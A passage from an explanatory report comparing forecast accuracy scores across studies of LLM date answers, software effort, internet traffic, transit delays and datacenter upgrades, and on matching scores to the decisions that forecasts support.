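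The scaled error reorders the models again, putting Llama-3.1-8B, last on the other two scores, in second place. Abbood and colleagues suspect that synthetic training data gave the Qwen and Phi models a poorer sense of which answers are plausible, since only the Llama models were trained without it. But the scaled error leaves out unreadable answers, which made up almost 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the Wikipedia questions without worked examples. Its second place also depends on a single run, on questions about less popular Wikipedia pages without worked examples. In that run, its average scaled error was 1.7, while the other five models' averages were between 9 and 27. Without that run, Llama-3.1-8B falls to fifth, as the last column shows.

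A constant answer can also have the lowest scaled error. In one subset of Test of Time, most of the correct answers were close to one another. Always giving the median answer was right only 0.1% of the time, but it had a lower scaled error than any of the models.

Allowing an error of one unit either way would raise the exact-match scores considerably, because 49% of the wrong answers to the Wikipedia questions were off by exactly 1, usually one year. Many of these answers were arguably right already, because someone's age can be either of two numbers if the table gives only their year of birth.

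### Software projects

Researchers who study software projects often predict effort, measured in hours of work rather than elapsed time. Their two most common scores have been pred(25), the share of estimates within 25% of the actual figure, and mean relative error, which is MAPE written as a fraction. Kitchenham and colleagues fitted three models to 81 projects and found that these scores ranked them differently:

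| Model | pred(25) | Mean relative error | Median of estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | **42%** | 0.697 | 1.045 |
| Median regression | **42%** | 0.652 | 1.000 |
| Regression on logarithms | 31% | **0.599** | 0.904 |

The regression on logarithms has the best mean relative error and the worst pred(25). Kitchenham and colleagues explain this using the ratio of the estimate to the actual figure, which is 1 for a perfect estimate. Mean relative error is the average distance of this ratio from 1, so it measures how widely the ratios are spread. They describe pred(25) as a measure of how sharply the ratios peak, which is only partly right because a wider spread also lowers pred(25).

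If every model's ratios followed a normal distribution centred on 1, the model with the smaller spread would always have more estimates within 25%, and both scores would rank the models in the same order. A mean relative error of 0.60 would then correspond to a pred(25) of about 26%, and 0.70 to about 23%. (The paper's own example of this conversion gives too high a percentage because it divides by a constant instead of multiplying.) But ordinary regression had 42% of its estimates within the band. More of its ratios were close to 1 than in a normal distribution, and others were far enough away to give it the worst mean relative error.

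Kitchenham and colleagues found no significant difference among the three models' absolute errors, so the results above don't show that any one model was closer in hours.

Mean relative error favours low forecasts because it divides by the actual figure, so an overestimate of a small project costs far more than an equal underestimate of a large one. Suppose a project is equally likely to take 100 hours or 400. These are the expected scores for three forecasts:

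| Forecast in hours | MAE | Error ÷ actual | Error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | **0.38** | 1.50 |
| 250 | 150 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 150 | 1.50 | **0.38** |

All three forecasts have the same MAE. The lowest forecast scores best when errors are divided by the actual figure, and the highest scores best when they are divided by the forecast. Kitchenham and colleagues point out that underestimates usually do more harm than overestimates, so mean relative error tends to reward the more harmful mistake. In their own comparison, the model that did best on this score typically estimated about 10% too low.

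Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd (2005), in *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, used a simulation to find out how often the choice of score changes the ranking. They generated 1,000 samples of 40 projects each from a formula based on a set of Finnish projects. On each sample, they compared regression with estimation by analogy, which averages the effort of past projects of similar size. Analogy had the lower mean relative error in 99.4% of samples. Regression had the lower error in 97.2% when they divided by the forecast instead of by the actual effort, and the lower MAE in 84.6%. Mean relative error and MAE therefore gave opposite rankings in at least 84% of samples.

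This rate is probably too high for the usual case, where several scores are applied to the same forecasts. Myrtveit and colleagues adjusted the analogy method to each score before using that score to compare the method with regression. When they adjusted it to only one score, they found a similar but less consistent pattern.

The direction of the reversal is also hard to explain. Their regression used logarithms, so it predicts roughly the median effort for a project of a given size, while analogy predicts roughly the mean, which is 37% higher in the simulated population. Calculated from that population's published spread, the mean relative error is 0.78 for forecasting the median and 1.12 for forecasting the mean, so regression should have scored better. If the error is divided by the forecast instead, the figures are 0.78 and 0.61, so analogy should have scored better. Myrtveit and colleagues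 may have swapped the results for these two scores. If so, the ranking would still depend on the score, but in the opposite direction.

The ranking in the simulation also depended on the sample. All 1,000 samples came from the same population, yet analogy ranked first on MAE in about 15% of them. Two studies of 40 projects each could therefore produce different rankings even if they used the same score.

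### Traffic and sales

The largest comparisons cover quantities such as internet traffic and sales. They show how scores can disagree, but their rates of disagreement do not apply to durations.

In *QUITOBENCH*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,290 records of traffic to services run by the payment company Alipay. Each model forecast each record under 18 settings, which gives 23,220 comparisons among the ten models. The model with the lowest MAE also had the lowest MSE in 54.4% of comparisons, so the choice between the two scores changed the winner in the other 45.6%.

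The overall ranking changed much less. Xue and colleagues ranked the models in every contest and averaged the ranks. A model called CrossFormer came first under both scores, and the bottom three places stayed the same. The other six models moved two or three places:

| Model | Place by MAE | Place by MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2 | 5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3 | 6 |
| PatchTST | 4 | 2 |
| TiRex | 5 | 7 |
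| iTransformer | 6 | 3 |
| TSMixer | 7 | 4 |

Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex, which were trained on other data but not on Alipay's, all rank lower under MSE, while PatchTST, iTransformer and TSMixer, which were trained on Alipay's data, all rank higher. Within each group, the order is the same under both scores. The reversals therefore probably reflect a real difference between the two kinds of model rather than chance.

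The method of averaging matters as much as the score. Ordering the models by average MAE instead of average MAE rank puts the top eight in the same order as average MSE rank does. Ordering them by average MSE changes the result even more, moving TimesFM-2.5 from sixth by average MSE rank to first. One of the benchmark's eight types of series, with strong trends but little regularity, accounts for about 97% of its average MSE, and TimesFM-2.5 does best on that type. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a single series affected the comparison of means but not the conclusion based on ranks.

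*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (Koutsandreas et al., 2022) reports a large study of forecasting methods that found only small discrepancies between scores. Scores in the same category, such as different kinds of percentage error, agreed most closely. But the study looked at average ranks, and the Alipay results show that these can be fairly stable while the winner changes in nearly half of the individual contests.

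Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, also found that the score made little difference. They compared 25 methods of forecasting monthly spending by 1,887 business customers of an online marketplace. Switching from a squared-error score to an absolute-error score moved first place from DeepAR to TimesFM 2.5, but the best four methods on absolute error were within 1% of one another. On sales data from Walmart, the same switch did not change the ranking of the seven methods tested.

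The ranking depended far more on what the methods forecast than on the choice of score. The marketplace's own method ranked second of nineteen at forecasting total spending but seventeenth at forecasting individual customers' spending. Individual customers' ups and downs largely cancel out in the total, so the total is easy to forecast and many methods do about equally well at it.

*Beyond MSE* (2026) replaced MSE, which measures accuracy only at the moments when data exist, with a score intended to cover the time in between. On five of the eight datasets, at least one pair of models changed order, and the best model changed on two. The model GraFITi came first on three datasets under MSE and on only one under the new score, but it still had the best average rank.

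### Why the rates differ

The share of forecaster pairs that change order from one score to another is a rough way to compare studies with different numbers of forecasters. These shares are calculated from the published scores.

| Study | Scores compared | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, transit delays | Acc@5 and MSE | 21 of 28 |
| Fang and colleagues, transit delays | Acc@5 and MAE | 11 of 28 |
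| Fang and colleagues, transit delays | MAE and MSE | 10 of 28 |
| Abbood and colleagues, dates and durations | Exact match and scaled error | 5 of 15 |
| Abbood and colleagues, dates and durations | Exact match and sMAPE | 2 of 15 |
| Kitchenham and colleagues, software effort | pred(25) and mean relative error | 2 of 3 |
| Xue and colleagues, internet traffic | Average ranks on MAE and MSE | 8 of 45 |
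| Islam and Mohammed, customer spending | Scaled squared and absolute error | 33 of 300 |
| Islam and Mohammed, Walmart sales | Scaled squared and absolute error | 0 of 21 |

Switching between two scores changes the ranking most often when they depend on different errors, as Acc@5 and MSE do. MAE lies between these two, and switching from it to either one changes the ranking about half as often.

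When both scores are based on absolute error, two forecasters can swap places only if their error-tolerance curves, which show the share of predictions within each tolerance, cross. Skewed outcomes make this more likely because the best prediction then depends on the score. If the outcomes were symmetric with a single peak, rankings could reverse only because the forecasters had different information or made different mistakes.

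Reversals are also more likely when forecasters have similar scores, because a small change in how a score weights errors can then change their order. Most of the reversals in the marketplace data are between methods with similar scores. But reversals can also happen when the gaps are large, as they were between Llama Instruct and the word-fragment SVR in the transit study.

Aggregate results can hide reversals that go in opposite directions. Suppose one forecaster wins 60 of 100 series on MAE and another wins the other 40. If switching to MSE reverses 20 of each forecaster's wins, the winner changes on 40 series, but the first forecaster still wins 60 to 40. Someone choosing one method for all the series could reasonably ignore these changes, but they matter to someone interested in a particular series.

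Some of the ranking changes on individual series are also due to noise. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) warns that a few series are not a reliable guide to which methods are best. A study of durations often has only one list of events, so it can't average over many series to smooth out the noise or the real disagreements between scores.

The rates in the table cannot be combined to estimate how often changing the score would reverse the ranking in a new comparison of duration forecasts, because these studies are not a random sample of forecasting comparisons. Kitchenham and colleagues presented their 81 projects as an example of scores disagreeing, and researchers have more reason to write about a reversal than about two scores that agree.

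## Which score suits which decision?

The right score depends on how much harm errors of different sizes do to the people who use the forecast. Acc@c suits decisions where errors inside the band do no harm and all errors outside it do equal harm. MAE suits decisions where the harm grows in proportion to the error, and MSE suits those where doubling the error quadruples the harm. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) leaves this choice to whoever makes the decision. A list of durations isn't enough to choose a score, because it doesn't show how much harm a wrong forecast does.

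### Connections, crews and blocked tracks

A tolerance band suits decisions with a deadline. Suppose a passenger on a delayed train plans to change to an hourly service, and the forecast leaves 5 minutes to spare. If the delay lasts 6 minutes longer than forecast, the passenger misses the connection, takes the next train and arrives an hour late. The same happens if the delay lasts 50 minutes longer than forecast. Acc@5 counts both errors as misses, which is appropriate because they have the same consequence for the passenger.

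A two-sided band suits the passenger less well when the delay is shorter than forecast, because the passenger makes the connection anyway. It better suits a lorry driver who uses a journey time forecast to book an unloading slot, if the warehouse turns away anyone more than 15 minutes early or late. Soft@20 would suit someone whose annoyance grows with each minute of waiting but who gives up after 20 minutes and takes a taxi.

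MAE suits some decisions about how long to book staff who are paid by the hour. For example, a manager books a repair crew for the forecast length of a job and pays double for overtime. Each minute of overtime wastes one minute's ordinary wages, because it would have cost half as much if booked in advance. Each minute the job finishes early wastes the same amount, because the crew is paid while idle. Ranking forecasters by MAE is therefore the same as ranking them by wasted wages.

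Squared error can be a reasonable measure when delays spread through a schedule. Suppose a train reaches a blocked section of track every 5 minutes, and controllers stop diverting trains at the forecast reopening time. If the blockage lasts 20 minutes longer than forecast, four trains wait 20, 15, 10 and 5 minutes, or 50 minutes in total. If it lasts 40 minutes longer, eight trains wait a total of 180 minutes. Doubling the error multiplies the total wait by 3.6 because a longer blockage holds up more trains, and for longer on average.

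This pattern would not continue for ever, because controllers would start diverting trains again after an hour or so. A ten-hour error would therefore do much less than 100 times the harm of a one-hour error. If the blockage ends earlier than predicted, the harm comes from a few unnecessary diversions and grows roughly in proportion to the error.

### When early and late errors cost different amounts

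All four scores ignore the direction of an error, but it matters to most users. Suppose a bus runs every 20 minutes and a rider reaches the stop at the time an app predicts. If the prediction is 2 minutes too early, the rider waits 2 minutes. If it is 2 minutes too late, the rider misses the bus and waits 18 minutes for the next one.

Newmark (2024), in *Assessing GTFS Accuracy*, compared five days of arrival predictions from Californian bus systems. In Modesto, when the bus came at or after the predicted time, the median wait was less than a minute, the shortest of the four systems with usable predictions. But most of Modesto's predictions were too late, so a rider who arrived at the predicted time would usually have missed the bus. At Big Blue Bus, waits were longer, but the rider would have caught the bus almost three-quarters of the time. When Newmark counted the wait for the next bus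 after a missed one and excluded waits of more than two hours, Big Blue Bus had the shortest average wait, at 5 to 10 minutes. That result also depends on how often the buses run.

If each minute of error causes a fixed loss, u when the forecast is too short and o when it is too long, the best forecast is a quantile, a duration that the event has a stated chance of not exceeding. The median is the 50% quantile. Raising the forecast by a minute reduces the loss by u if the event outlasts the forecast and increases it by o if it doesn't. The expected reduction and increase are equal when the chance of the event ending within the forecast time is u/(u + o).

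For the repair crew on double pay, u and o are equal, so the manager should book the median. At time and a half, an overtime minute wastes half as much money as an idle one, so the manager should book the 33% quantile. Two jobs in three will then run over. If running over costs 19 times as much per minute as finishing early, the best forecast is the 95% quantile.

The matching score is quantile loss, which adds u for each minute the forecast is too low and o for each minute it is too high. MAE can be badly misleading here. Under the lognormal beliefs used earlier, the median is 13 minutes and the 95% quantile is about 164 minutes. Reporting that quantile instead of the median raises the expected MAE from 37 minutes to 144, so a forecaster who gave the user the number they needed would probably rank last.

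### Software upgrades in datacenters

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Duration Prediction for Software Upgrades in Datacenters*, studied a decision of this kind at Meta. The company takes groups of servers out of service for a fixed period, the upgrade window, and installs as many upgrades as it can. Part of the window goes unused if the forecasts are too long, and some servers don't finish in time if they are too short. Operators then mark the unfinished servers for repair, move their work elsewhere and may have to inspect them to find out whether they are faulty or just slow.

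Meta wants at least 95% of upgrades to finish within the window, so Ding and colleagues aimed for forecasts in which at least 95% of upgrades take less time than predicted. They compared models trained on squared error, absolute error, Huber loss and quantile loss. The models trained on the first three losses overestimated the duration of only about half of the upgrades. The model trained on quantile loss reached 95%, but its MAE was 1.2 to 2.4 times as high as the others'.

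To choose among quantile models, the researchers used the MAE as the score if a model met the 95% target, and multiplied it by a penalty if it didn't. For upgrades to network cards, one candidate overestimated 94% of durations and another nearly all of them. They chose the second, although its MAE was 2.4 times as high. The paper gives the penalty weight as 10, which would multiply the first candidate's MAE by only 1.6, so the first should have won. However, the published scores imply a multiplier of about 600.

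They also simulated the scheduling of one group of servers with 14,515 requested upgrades. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Forecast | Scheduled | Completed | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed worst-case duration | 9,241 | 9,234 | 7 |
| Average for each type of upgrade | 11,604 | 11,495 | 109 |
| Model trained on squared error | 12,041 | 11,941 | 100 |
| Model trained on quantile loss | 11,972 | 11,963 | 9 |

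The model trained on squared error had the lowest MAE of the four. It missed the target for overestimates by a wide margin but easily met Meta's real goal, with 99% of its scheduled upgrades finishing in time. One likely reason is that a window can hold several upgrades, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

The quantile model completed only 22 more upgrades, but it had 9 cancellations instead of 100. Whether that justifies its higher MAE depends on how much harm a cancellation does. The trial in Meta's live system doesn't resolve this, because it compared the quantile model only with the old worst-case durations. In that comparison, the quantile model completed 41% more upgrades.

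### Scores that reward useless forecasts

A forecaster can sometimes score well with predictions that help nobody, such as predicting an hour for every delay when any prediction within 60 minutes counts as correct. A contest to predict changes in armed conflict had a similar problem. Its score rewarded forecasts for getting the direction of change right and included a tolerance. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) shows that the best forecasts to submit under this score were rarely larger than the tolerance, which encouraged forecasters to predict little change. The contest's scoring committee also thought the score made forecasts too cautious.

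Kalair and Connaughton describe a more serious flaw in an English measure of traffic forecasts in *Dynamic and interpretable hazard-based models of traffic incident durations*. Highways England, which ran the main roads, judged its traffic information service on incidents that lasted more than an hour. For each one, it took the prediction made halfway through the incident and calculated the error as a percentage of the actual duration. The target was an average error below 35%, and the reported figure was 35.49%.

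Kalair and Connaughton point out that if predictions are scored at the halfway point of each incident, a forecaster who always predicted double the elapsed time would get a perfect score. If an incident lasts 100 minutes, the forecaster would predict exactly 100 at the 50-minute mark. But the same rule predicts 20 minutes when the incident is 10 minutes old and 180 minutes when it is 90 minutes old, so it is useless to a driver or a traffic controller.

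The flaw comes from using the outcome to decide which prediction to score, since nobody knows when an incident is halfway through until it has ended. A better measure would score the predictions made at fixed times, such as 30 minutes after the start, for every incident still in progress. At 30 minutes, the doubling rule predicts an hour for all of them, so it has no advantage over any other constant prediction. Kalair and Connaughton used fixed times for some of their own tests. On the halfway measure, their best model had an average error of 21.6% for incidents on London's M25 motorway. That is well within the target, but it is hard to judge when a rule that uses no traffic data would have an error of 0%.

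### Published standards for arrival predictions

Boston's transit agency, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), publishes weekly accuracy figures for its bus and subway predictions. Its *Arrival Prediction Accuracy* uses a tolerance band that depends on how far away the vehicle is predicted to be. Britain's Real Time Information Group (RTIG), which advises transport authorities and bus operators, recommends similar bands in *Accuracy and Quality of Real Time Predictions* (2020). The table shows how many minutes before or after the predicted time a vehicle can arrive for the prediction to count as accurate.

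| Predicted minutes until arrival | MBTA, early | MBTA, late | RTIG, early | RTIG, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 6 to 12 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 12 to 18 | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 18 to 30 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Both standards allow less error when a vehicle comes early than when it comes late, except in the last three minutes. Both use a wider band for vehicles further away, whose arrival is harder to predict. Errors that far ahead may also matter less, because a rider can check the app again before leaving for the stop.

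RTIG rates 90% accuracy as excellent and anything up to 70% as unsatisfactory. These ratings are hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance bands used. MBTA's bands are at least as wide as RTIG's at every distance, so the same predictions score at least as high under MBTA's standard, and often higher. *How on-target is that ETA, really?*, an article by the transit software company Swiftly, describes how agencies and companies set slightly different limits and then could not compare their results. Several of them now support a common benchmark.

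The sudden changes in width also let a supplier improve its score by displaying a later time than it expects. Under MBTA's standard, a prediction of 11 minutes is accurate if the bus arrives in 8.5 to 14.5 minutes. A prediction of 12 minutes is accurate if the bus arrives in 8 to 18 minutes, which includes every arrival that the first prediction covers. If a supplier expects the bus in 11 minutes, displaying 12 can raise its score and cannot lower it, but makes riders more likely to miss the bus. The same problem occurs just below 3 and 6 minutes. There is no evidence that any supplier does this, but suppliers do have an incentive to, because Swiftly reports that MBTA used this kind of measure to choose a supplier.

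The band used by Caltrans widens smoothly and doesn't have this loophole. As the predicted time increases, the earliest acceptable arrival moves later, so a longer prediction always excludes some early arrivals that a shorter one would accept. However, the band is almost symmetric for distant buses. At 10 minutes away, it allows 2.42 minutes early and 2.44 minutes late, although Caltrans considers missing a bus much worse than waiting for one. Caltrans addresses this with a separate goal that at least 75% of predictions should let the rider catch the bus.

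Newmark objects that bands count a huge error the same as a small one and ignore how often the buses run. Missing an hourly bus means a much longer wait than missing one that runs every five minutes. RTIG suggests setting different bands for frequent urban services and hourly rural ones, which would address the second objection but not the first.

### A procedure for comparing forecasters

1. Fix the score and any band before testing, and base them on the decision. If passengers have 5 minutes to change trains, the band should be 5 minutes. Anyone who chooses after seeing the results can pick a score that favours a particular forecaster. RTIG also advises keeping the measure unchanged, so that agencies can compare suppliers and versions of the software over time.

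2. Tell the forecasters which score applies and which predictions will count. Otherwise, some may report a median and others a mean, and the ranking will partly depend on who guessed correctly. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* criticises studies that compare methods on MAE after training only their own method on absolute error.

3. Include a constant forecast, calculated from past events and suited to the score, such as the 95% quantile for a 95% target. It shows how much of a forecaster's score comes from information about individual events. It is also worth testing a simple rule such as doubling the elapsed time. If a useless rule wins, the evaluator needs a different measure.

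4. Publish the whole error-tolerance curve, together with MAE and a list of the largest misses. Readers who need a different tolerance can then find the accuracy at that tolerance for themselves. MAE includes the errors beyond the end of the plotted curve, and the list lets readers check whether the worst errors come from costly mistakes or faulty records.

5. Give signed errors, including the shares of forecasts that were too low and too high. Percentiles are useful too. Newmark calculates how much earlier than predicted a rider must arrive to catch the bus 95% of the time. The answer was under 200 seconds on every Big Blue Bus route but at least ten minutes on some routes elsewhere.

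6. Attach an uncertainty interval to the difference between each pair of forecasters, calculated from their errors on the same events. Pairing the errors removes much of the noise from events that both find hard. If a storm caused many of the delays, the evaluator should resample whole days instead of single delays.

### One headline score or several?

An agency that has to choose one supplier can do so with a single score announced in advance, which also tells forecasters what to aim for. If several scores count equally, many suppliers can claim to be the best, as six of the eight forecasters could in the New York study. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* warns that conflicting incentives leave forecasters without a clear objective.

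Several scores are useful because errors in the same forecast affect people differently. A passenger with a connection to catch may care only about errors of more than 5 minutes, while the manager who pays the relief crew cares about every minute. Newmark proposes a range of measures and leaves each agency to choose among them. Using more measures also makes it harder to hide a weakness. Modesto's short waits, for example, looked good until the share of missed buses was reported too.

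Combining all the criteria into one formula also causes problems. The score in the conflict contest rewarded both size and direction, but it encouraged forecasters to report a quantity that was hard to interpret. The score in the datacenter study is easier to understand, but which model scores best depends on an arbitrary penalty.

A sensible compromise is to rank the forecasters by one score and publish the others to describe the forecasts. If two groups of users need different numbers, the agency can ask each forecaster for both, such as a median to display to passengers and a 90% quantile for booking relief crews. It could then score the median by absolute error and the 90% quantile by quantile loss.
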